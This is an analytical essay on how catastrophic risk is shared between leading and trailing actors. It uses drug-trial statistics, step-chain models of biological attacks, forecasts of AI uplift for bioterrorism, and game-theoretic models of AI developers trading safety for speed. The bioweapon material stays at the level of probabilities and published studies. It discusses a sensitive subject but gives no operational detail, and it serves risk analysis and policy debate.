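Schuhmacher and colleagues define success in drug development as meeting the company's own targets for efficacy, safety and sales as well as the regulator's standards. A dangerous breakthrough may need no approval and no customers. According to Norstella, about 13 percent of drugs that enter human trials get through Phase II, but only half of these reach the market. Some of the others would have worked to a degree, and companies drop some because a competitor is ahead or the market looks too small. The makers of a weapon might accept something crude that no regulator would approve, so drug success rates could understate their chances.

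The rates could also overstate the risk of an accident, because a drug company spends years and very large sums trying to make a candidate succeed, while nobody is trying to cause an accident. The similarity that Dasgupta and Maskin predict comes from competition for a prize and need not extend to accidents, which depend more on each laboratory's equipment and habits.

A molecule that poisons volunteers in Phase I counts as a failure in drug statistics, but it would be a success for someone looking for a poison.

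## Whether the leader or the smaller teams carry most of the risk

The leader's share of the total risk depends on how many smaller teams there are and how much less likely each of them is to succeed. Suppose a leader has a 5 percent chance of a dangerous breakthrough each year, and 200 smaller teams have a 0.05 percent chance each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9995^200, or 14 percent. Without the leader, the chance that at least one of the smaller teams succeeds is 9.5 percent.

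The leader in this example is 100 times as likely to succeed as any other team, but the 200 other teams together carry about twice the leader's hazard. With 100 smaller teams the two parts would be about equal, and with 50 the leader would carry two thirds of the total. In general, smaller teams with equal hazards together carry more than the leader when their number exceeds the leader's hazard divided by the hazard of one smaller team.

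The leader can carry most of the risk if the smaller teams' chances depend on a shared cause. If all 200 smaller teams follow the same route, and that route has only a 1 percent chance of working, their combined chance is at most 1 percent, compared with the leader's 5 percent. This is true even if each smaller team's own chance is still 0.05 percent.

### How quickly the chance falls with rank

A field usually has a leader, a second team not far behind, then a third, and then a long tail, rather than one leader and many equals. If the team ranked r has 1/r of the leader's hazard, the second team has half of it and the third has a third. In a field of 100, the other 99 teams together have 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2 times the leader's hazard. If the hazard falls as 1/r² instead, the second team has a quarter of the leader's hazard and the third has a ninth, and the same 99 teams together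 have only about 0.6 times the leader's hazard.

| Hazard of the team ranked r (leader = 1) | Total for the other 99 teams | Leader's share of the total | Share of the top ten, including the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√r | 17.6 | 5% | 27% |
| 1/r | 4.2 | 19% | 56% |
| 1/r² | 0.6 | 61% | 95% |

The leader and the other teams combined carry equal risk when the hazard falls with rank r roughly as 1/r^1.7. The number of smaller teams also matters much more in some fields than in others. In the 1/r field, adding 900 more teams raises the others' total from 4.2 to 6.5 times the leader's hazard, and adding still more would raise it without limit. In the 1/r² field, the others' total could never exceed 0.65 times the leader's hazard, however many teams were added.

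In the 1/r field, the teams ranked second to tenth carry 37 percent of the hazard, about twice the leader's share. Someone who focused only on the leader or only on the many tiny teams would overlook this part of the risk.

Outsiders can often see a team's budget or staff, but not its hazard. If budgets fall with rank r as 1/r and a team's chance of success is proportional to its budget, the hazard also falls as 1/r. But if doubling the budget quadruples the chance, the hazard falls as 1/r² and the leader carries most of the risk. The answer therefore depends on how steeply the chance of success rises with resources, and it can rise very steeply when a task has many difficult steps.

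### A chain of steps

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) works out this effect for biological attacks. It compares the many people with few resources to the few powerful actors, such as governments. An actor must complete several steps between intending harm and causing a biological event, and a failure at any step ends the attempt.

The model rests on two assumptions about power, meaning an actor's overall capability. First, power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Second, an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest actors to near 100 percent for the strongest. If an actor has a chance s of passing each of N independent steps, its chance of completing the chain is s^N.

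Suppose there are a quarter as many actors at each doubling of power. Low on the curve, doubling an actor's power roughly doubles its chance of success at each step, which multiplies its chance of completing a six-step chain by about 64. The stronger group therefore carries about 16 times as much risk, even with a quarter as many actors. Near the top of the curve, more power barely raises the chance of success, so the risk falls as the actors become rarer.

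The most dangerous level of power lies between these extremes, and it rises with the number of steps. For example, suppose an actor of power x has a chance of x/(1 + x) of passing each step. With six steps, actors at the most dangerous level pass each step 67 percent of the time. With four steps the figure is 50 percent, and with three it is 33 percent. With two steps, no level carries more risk than the weakest.

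Sandberg and Nelson conclude that an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. They also find that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. Suppose 5 strong actors have a 90 percent chance of success at each step, 10,000 weak ones have a 20 percent chance, and everyone tries once. If an attack takes six steps, the expected number of successes is about 2.7 among the strong actors and 0.6 among the weak ones. If it takes four, the expected numbers are about 3.3 and 16.

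| Steps | Expected successes, 5 strong actors | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 16 |

With six steps, the strong actors lead by about four to one. With five, the groups are about equal, and with four, the weak actors lead by about five to one. Each step removed shifts the ratio toward the weak actors by a factor of 4.5, which is the strong actors' 90 percent chance per step divided by the weak actors' 20 percent. Making the steps easier can have the same effect. If a new tool raised the weak actors' chance from 20 to 30 percent per step, they would lead by nearly three to one even with six steps.

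The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that all 10,000 weak actors are alike. If 100 of them had a 60 percent chance per step, we would expect 4.7 successes from those 100 at six steps, more than from the five strong actors. A large group can therefore be dangerous because of a few capable members, even if its typical member poses almost no threat.

### One step that is much harder than the rest

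The steps need not be equally hard. Montague argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that one of them is so difficult that it excludes nearly everyone. He considers only new agents that could cause a global catastrophe. Their developers, he says, would have to test whether an agent spreads and repeat the test after each change, because spread depends mostly on the surroundings and can't be calculated from the design. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones.

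Adding such a step to the four-step example shifts nearly all the risk to the strong actors. If strong actors pass it half the time and weak actors pass it once in 10,000 tries, the expected number of successes is 1.6 for the strong and 0.0016 for the weak, a ratio of about a thousand to one. This shift happens only because resources help so much with the extra step. A step that was equally hard for everybody would lower the total risk without changing each group's share.

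Montague rules out lone individuals because they cannot afford the testing, and well-meaning scientists because nobody completes so many rounds of development by accident. He thinks states mostly avoid such weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves malevolent medium-sized groups, which are large enough to pay for the testing and small enough to escape notice. His example is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

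Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says argued that weak actors as a class "represent the bulk of the danger". But they write nearly the opposite in their abstract, that the expected perpetrator "would likely be highly powered". They write that weak actors become the more likely perpetrators only if the number of steps falls, and that when steps are unequal, the hardest one limits actors most. Montague's argument is therefore better understood as an application of their model than a refutation.

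Montague's argument is weakest on the size of the obstacle. He acknowledges at the start that there are no empirical data on what modern methods can achieve, and he derives the difficulty of testing from general features of biology and engineering. His conclusion also covers only the most extreme outcomes. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be far below his threshold, and he puts laboratory leaks of natural pathogens in a separate category. Someone could accept his argument and still think that weaker actors carry much of the risk of smaller disasters.

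### Whether AI helps the weaker actors more

Montague does not expect AI to remove the obstacle, because he thinks the missing ingredient is real-world data, which reasoning cannot supply. Others expect technology to open the field to many more people. *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, a sceptical essay, quotes an interview in which the philosopher Toby Ord said that the pool of people who might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger as biotechnology spreads. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 report which found that several leading AI laboratories had restricted their systems because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

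*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how help from AI would change the risk from lone actors and very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people at each level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the yearly chance that such a person would try, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. In the AI scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points, and AI also helps people plan an attack.

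The estimated chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent a year. The 90 percent range in the AI scenario is very wide, from 0.15 to about 13 percent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

Righetti's inputs also show who would carry the risk. The last column of the table multiplies the first three quantities to give the expected number of attempts per year by people able to make a virus, including attempts that would be stopped.

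| Training | People | Share able to make a virus, without AI help → with it | Yearly chance of trying, per million people | Expected attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science or engineering degree | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.13 |
| Other | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.04 |

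Without AI help, the biologists account for about half of these attempts. The graduates in the second group outnumber them 133 to 1, but each biologist is about 200 times as dangerous as a graduate. With AI help, a biologist is only about 18 times as dangerous, so the graduates account for roughly 70 percent of the attempts and the biologists for a tenth.

The shift follows from the assumption that AI helps people with less training much more. AI is assumed to double the share of biologists who could make a virus, but to multiply the share of graduates who could make one by eleven. A tool that doubled everybody's chance would double the total risk and leave the proportion from each group unchanged.

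A larger forecasting study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic of any kind with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached certain capabilities.

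In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

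Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the conditional forecast would then put the risk at 1.5 percent. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts after o3 had passed the test, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the two panels consisted of different people and the second used a slightly broader definition of the event, but it suggests that people can find a condition more alarming when it is hypothetical than after it has come true.

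The second panel also predicted the results of an eight-week randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 novices. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete three basic laboratory tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

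After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. It would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat with newer models found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the internet group.

A fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success would therefore raise the estimated risk by much less, presumably because the forecasters see other obstacles that AI would not remove. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also argues that access to knowledge is only one part of what an attack requires. It cites a RAND study with 45 participants in which teams using AI and the internet did not plan attacks significantly better than teams using the internet alone. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed practitioners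 with decades of laboratory experience and came away reassured that near-term AI might change less than people expect.

Both experiments used AI models that are now well behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The experiments also tested only how much AI helps individuals and small teams. None of these forecasts compares the added risk from novices with the risk from states or organised groups that use the same models.

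### Lone actors, groups and states

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model, think this neglect is widespread. They argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) that AI safety work focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They add that tests for pandemic risk are a poor guide to other weapons, such as chemical agents and improvised explosives, which involve different technical steps.

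Their second point fits the chain model well. A weapon that requires fewer or easier steps favours weaker actors, so the most likely user of an improvised explosive may differ from the most likely user of an engineered virus. Righetti, too, calls the lone-actor scenario one narrow pathway and says that state misuse needs its own analysis.

The risk an actor poses also depends on whether it wants to attack. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, but noted that non-state actors have attempted them before. If strong actors, taken together, were four times as likely as weak ones to succeed when they tried, but only a tenth as willing to try, the weak actors would account for more of the risk.

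States can also cause a disaster without attacking anyone. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), former Biden COVID response coordinator Ashish Jha says he worries less about a state choosing to use a biological weapon than about an accidental release from a deliberate programme. Such accidents could easily matter as much as lone attackers. If ten programmes each had a 0.1 percent chance a year of starting an epidemic by accident, their combined risk would be about 1 percent a year, which is Righetti's whole estimate for lone actors with AI help.

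In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the blogger almauroni answered Hersman and Nelson by questioning the motives of loners, states and terrorist groups alike. almauroni argued that an angry loner could more easily buy a rifle and that states with weapons programmes could make do with older agents, and asked which existing terrorist groups have such ambitions at all. If almauroni is right, the total risk is lower than most of these estimates, but it doesn't follow that any one kind of actor accounts for most of the remaining risk.

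### Who is first and who comes later

Over several years, the leader's advantage also depends on whether success takes one lucky find or a series of advances. Suppose a leader completes one stage per year on average, while each of ten followers averages two years per stage. If success takes only one stage, the leader has a 17 percent chance of being first, because any of the ten followers could get lucky early. If it takes five stages, the leader's chance rises to 43 percent, because a follower would have to get lucky several times. With only one follower, the leader's chance would be 67 percent for one stage and 86 percent for five.

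Followers can add to the risk even if none of them overtakes the leader, because they usually continue after the leader finishes. In the five-stage example, the leader needs five years on average, and between five and six of the ten followers will typically have finished by the end of the tenth year. Each later success adds another team that could misuse or mishandle the breakthrough, though these successes may hardly matter if the breakthrough does its harm at once, as when a company loses control of an AI system.

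The first success can also speed up the others, as with the transistor, and may let them skip some steps. In the earlier example of 5 strong and 10,000 weak actors, removing two of the six steps turns a four-to-one lead for the strong actors into a five-to-one lead for the weak ones. Even Montague's hardest step is a barrier only until someone completes it and hands over the result. He defines the relevant actor as whoever develops the agent, and notes that someone else may use it.

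How much risk later holders add depends on how soon they arrive. If each holder had a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the leader alone would create a risk of about 5 percent in the first decade. A new holder every four years would raise the total to about 9 percent, one every year to 24 percent, and one every six months to 41 percent.

The atomic bomb spread fairly slowly. *A Cold War Model for AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025) points out that the American monopoly lasted only four years, but only three more countries followed the Soviet Union in the next fifteen: Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By 1965, the five countries had possessed the bomb for a combined 55 years, of which the United States accounted for 20. If every country had been equally likely to misuse or mishandle its weapons in each year it had them, the leader would have carried little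 more than a third of the risk over those two decades. If the other four had followed at one-year intervals, its share would have been 22 percent.

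## How competition changes the speed and care of each team

Most of the calculations so far used a fixed hazard rate for each team and changed only the number of teams. But a team that sees a new rival may spend more, give up, or skip tests it would otherwise have run. An extra team can therefore add much more or much less to the total risk than its own hazard, depending on how the others react.

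Economists first worked out how competition affects speed, in models of firms racing for a patent. Models that include safety came later, and most are about AI.

### Paying for a hazard rate

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race between identical firms. Each firm spends an amount x at the start, which buys it a hazard rate h for the whole race. The first to succeed takes the entire prize, worth W. If the rivals' rates add up to a and the interest rate is r, the firm's expected profit is:

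W × h/(a + h + r) − x

The fraction is the firm's share of the total rate, as in the earlier formula for the chance of being first, with r added because a later prize is worth less today.

Each new rival lowers the chance that a given amount of spending will win the prize. Once there are at least two firms, they respond to newcomers by spending less. These cuts only partly offset the hazard the newcomer adds, so the first success still comes sooner on average.

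Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model, changed only the way firms pay, and the effect on each firm's spending reversed. Their firms spend x per year and stop as soon as anybody wins. Leaving aside any fixed starting cost, the expected profit is then:

(W × h − x)/(a + h + r)

More rivals make the race shorter, which reduces a firm's expected cost as well as its expected prize. A firm that wins today gains the prize minus the value of still being in the race tomorrow. Having more rivals lowers that value, so the firm has less reason to wait and spends more to win now.

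The table compares the two models for a prize of $100 million and an interest rate of 5 percent. Spending $4 million produces a hazard of 10 percent a year, and the hazard grows with the square root of spending.

| Firms | Each firm's spending, paid at the start | Average wait | Each firm's spending per year, paid until someone wins | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.3 million | 2.9 years | $3.6 million | 5.3 years |
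| 5 | $7.6 million | 1.5 years | $5.1 million | 1.8 years |
| 10 | $4.3 million | 1.0 years | $5.6 million | 0.8 years |

If each firm's hazard stayed the same, going from two firms to ten would multiply the total hazard by five. The total rises only threefold when firms pay at the start, like a team that has to build a laboratory or a data centre before it can begin. It rises more than sixfold when firms pay as they go, like a team that mostly pays salaries and rents its computers.

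Loury also concluded that too many firms may enter the race, and this holds in Lee and Wilde's version too. In the example with payment at the start, ten firms spend $43 million in total, while two spend $25 million. If the invention is worth $100 million to society as well, the net gain falls from about $63 million with two firms to $52 million with ten. Each of the ten still expects a profit of about $5 million, so an eleventh would want to join. A newcomer counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, although it takes most of that chance from the other firms. If the breakthrough is dangerous, reaching it earlier does further harm, which no entrant has to make up for.

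Both models assume constant hazard rates, so years of past work give a firm no advantage. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, pointed out that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can pull ahead. If past work does count, a follower may drop out even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has some way to jump ahead. Counting the teams that entered would then overstate how many are still trying hard.

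### Duplicated work and simultaneous discoveries

Teams that keep their results secret repeat one another's experiments. Growth economists often model this by making useful research effort proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power below one. If the power is 0.75, a thousand teams do as much useful work as 178 teams that never overlap. If each team alone has a 0.1 percent chance of success, this overlap lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63 percent to 16 percent. Gan similarly assumes that quadrupling the computing power an AI laboratory uses for research only doubles the pace of that research.

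Adding more teams can overcome duplication, but not the shared obstacle in the drug examples. If the effective number of independent teams is the actual number raised to the power of 0.75, ten thousand teams are equivalent to a thousand independent ones, which brings the chance of a breakthrough back to 63 percent.

In many cases, several people have independently made the same scientific discovery. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases. Two people or groups made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, four in 17, and five or more in the rest.

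The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that chance alone would produce similar numbers. If a thousand people each reach at random for one of a thousand ripe apples, about 368 apples will have no hands on them, 368 will have one, 184 will have two, 61 will have three and 15 will have four. The calculation is the same for a thousand teams that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

Price's apple model fits less well for the largest groups. It gives about four cases with five or more discoverers, but Merton had 17. Some discoveries were probably much easier to make than others, because a new instrument or an earlier result had put them within everyone's reach. Merton's list also leaves out people who gave up a project when they heard somebody else had finished it, so it understates how many were close. When several teams were close to the same discovery, stopping one would mostly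 have delayed the result, and competition mainly affected how soon it came and how carefully the winner worked.

### Giving up safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

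A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it ε/n because it wins one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives s = μ/(en), so:

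P(disaster) = 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and 0 otherwise

With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is zero for two teams, 60 percent for five and 80 percent for ten. Each team in a field of ten is half as likely to win as in a field of five, so the expected harm to it from its own carelessness is halved, but it still gains just as much by cutting safety. In this formula, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so the two matter equally. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 would take full precautions, but with an enmity of 1 they would run a risk of 80 percent.

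The result changes when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The most capable team then always wins, and weaker teams cut safety to improve their chances. A team takes full precautions if its capability is at least T = en − e + 1, and otherwise chooses s = c/T. The risk is:

P(disaster) = 1 − μn/((n + 1)T) if μ is less than T

P(disaster) = (T/μ)^n/(n + 1) if μ is T or more

At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. With two teams, T is 1.5, and a disaster is possible only if both teams fall below it. The chance of that is a quarter squared, or 6.25 percent, and the winner then has a one-third chance of causing a disaster. With five teams, T rises to 3, so half of the teams would cut corners on average. But a team that cuts corners can win only if all five fall below 3, which happens about 3 percent of the time.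 The winner then has a one-in-six chance of causing a disaster.

The table also includes the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, so it cuts safety when the two are close in capability. All the figures use e = 0.5.

| Teams | μ = 1: no information | Own capability known | All capabilities known | μ = 6: no information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
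|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 0% | 3.8% | 33% |

Adding teams reduces the risk only up to a point. At μ = 6, the risk is lowest with five teams, rises above its two-team level by ten, and reaches 46 percent with twenty. By then T exceeds 6, so even the most capable team cuts corners on safety.

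The benefit of a larger field also depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. With five teams at μ = 6, the average team has a 25 percent chance of building a dangerous AI, compared with 12.5 percent with two. The overall risk is low because the careless teams nearly always lose. If the losers also finished and used their systems at the safety levels they had chosen, the chance of at least one disaster would be 23 percent with two teams and 76 percent with five, although the teams might choose different safety levels if they expected this.

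### When two rivals are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which any player can trigger the catastrophe. Each player decides how far to loosen the restraints on its version of a technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but loosening them beyond some unknown level, which is the same for everybody, destroys all the players. The least restrained player determines the risk, so anyone who is more careful gives up strength without making the world safer. All the players therefore end up at the level set by the one most eager to win.

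Polborn illustrates the result with a case in which the risk rises steadily as restraints loosen. If v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and k measures how decisively the contest favours the stronger player, the lowest risk that competition can sustain is:

P(catastrophe) = 1/(1 + n(n + v)/((n − 1)kv))

With v = 0.1 and k = 3, the risk is 6.7 percent for two players, 4.5 percent for five and 2.6 percent for ten. At k = 30, when a small advantage nearly decides the contest, the risks are 42, 32 and 21 percent. A single developer would be safer still, so the risk is highest with two. This holds whenever winning is worth no more to the players than avoiding the catastrophe.

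Polborn's result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because the models differ in when carelessness harms a team. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the field grows. In Polborn's, a player that goes too far dies whether or not it would have won, and this danger doesn't shrink when more players join. The gain from a slightly stronger technology does shrink, because it is less likely to change who wins in a large field.

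Polborn's players all face the same unknown threshold, so their risks are perfectly correlated, and a level that is safe for one is safe for all. If each player's technology had an independent threshold and everyone kept to the same level of restraint, the extra players' caution would no longer make up for their numbers, and the risk in the k = 3 example would be 13 percent with two players and 23 percent with ten.

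Every player being as reckless as possible is also always an equilibrium in this model, meaning that no player could do better by changing its choice alone. Polborn's formula assumes that the players settle on the best equilibrium available.

### Racing at an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that having more firms makes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) more dangerous when speed and safety compete for the same resources. AGI would match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves part of the pool from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

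A simple contest shows why this can happen. Suppose each firm splits its budget between speed and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on speed, and the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is the share of its own budget that it spent on safety. A firm gains only if it wins and avoids disaster. With equal budgets, two firms would each put 33 percent of their money into speed, five firms 44 percent and ten firms 47 percent. The firms' combined budget is the same in each case, so less money goes to safety when more firms compete.

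Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative, even for the firm that achieves it. The firms keep racing anyway. Dziuda explained why to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose that safe success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 50 in a disaster, and there is a 70 percent chance that the first AGI causes one. The winner's expected payoff is then 30 − 35, or −5. A firm that stays out while others race has an expected payoff of −35, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. If joining gives it a one in five chance of winning and changes nothing else, its expected payoff rises to −29, so joining is better than staying out even though the firm expects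 a loss either way.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues further that if a disaster would harm every player equally, whoever caused it, that harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. In the example, joining is better by 6 whether the harm is 50 or 5,000. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players race despite an expected loss the "suicide region". Tan finds that this region widens as the harm grows, because deployment then has a negative expected value in more of the situations where players still deploy. Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything.

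The cancellation is exact only if a player's own decision has no effect on the chance of disaster. If joining raised that chance from 70 to 72 percent, the firm would have an expected gain of 5.6 from its chance at the prize and an added expected loss equal to 2 percent of the loss from a disaster. It would still join if a disaster meant a loss of 50, but not if it meant a loss of 500. Tan's conclusion therefore applies best to a player who is sure that a rival will soon deploy something equally dangerous. It applies less well to a leading laboratory with no close rival, because the laboratory's own choice determines much of the risk.

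Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may deploy AI too early if being first brings an advantage, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. Premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. So although similarity can lower the chance that anyone succeeds, as with drugs that share a target, it can also make those who might succeed less careful.

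### When a leader pauses

In most of these models, the players choose once and never respond to what the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time. The paper followed a September call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up.

Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and the hazard may grow as that firm moves further ahead. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's.

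What happens depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a permanent slow pace. Racing increases both firms' profits by more than the danger costs them.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, the firms may race or may keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

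In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. The leader starts slightly ahead and could wait at the safety threshold for its rival to catch up. If the rival will then slow down too, both can stay safe permanently. If the rival will keep racing, the leader gains only a short period of safety by waiting and loses the lead. Its expected payoff is then 0.340 for each unit of its current profits, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

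Unlike in Tan's result, a greater hazard favours restraint here. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can lower the danger by slowing down, and each can respond to the other. Faster safety research also helps, since it lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 0.2. But when the leader is far beyond the safety threshold, it may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

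Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a rival sees a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can race in private and build a lead before the rival responds. With g at one half and a delay of six months, the secret lead would equal three months of full-speed work. When the hazard is in the middle range, too long a delay can make restraint fail.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to disagree, since in their model the outcome is safest when nobody knows anything about anyone's capability. But the two papers concern different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut safety in a single decision, whereas teams that interact repeatedly can see what their rivals do and slow down on the condition that the rivals do too.

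Gan uses a model of three AI laboratories to estimate how strong the temptation to hurry might be. Each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while an industry that decided jointly would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of each laboratory's threshold. Another 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the wish to win the commercial prize.

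In Gan's model, if speed did not affect the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, close to the 6 percent that joint decisions would achieve. If each laboratory still competed for the prize but took into account all the hazard it added, the probability would fall to 33 percent. The two causes multiply each other, so the contribution of each depends on which is removed first. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would devote half their computing power to research, which partly builds in the conclusion that the prize matters most.

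The models differ on whether rivals would follow a laboratory that slowed down on its own. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account, a firm that could convincingly commit to a safer, slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when one of n equal laboratories slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times the value that each laboratory keeps even if it loses. This is always true with two laboratories, but the prize must be more than three times that value with three laboratories and more than fifteen times with five. Rivals are therefore less likely to follow when there are more laboratories.

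### Evidence from structural biology

Nobody can run these races as an experiment, but structural biologists also compete to be first, and outsiders can measure how careful their work is. Researchers who determine a protein's three-dimensional structure deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when they collected their data and when they deposited the structure, along with standard measures of how precise it is and how well it fits the data.

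The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They estimated each project's scientific potential from what was known about the protein before anyone had solved its structure, then compared projects with high and low potential. The more promising projects attracted more competing teams, which finished them faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

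Promising proteins might be harder to work with, which would lower the quality of their structures even without rivalry. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at researchers in large structural genomics projects, whose job was to solve many structures and who had less to gain from publishing first. If difficulty explained the pattern, the pattern should have been just as strong among these researchers, but it was considerably weaker. This is good evidence that the race caused much of the haste.

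The advantage of winning these races was smaller than in the models. In a companion study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race were 18 percent less likely to publish in a leading journal and received 20 percent fewer citations than the winners. The losing teams still received about 45 percent of the two teams' combined citations, whereas in Loury's model the loser gets nothing. Structural biologists who answered a survey expected a larger penalty for losing than the actual one. Teams may therefore hurry because they overestimate the difference between finishing first and second.

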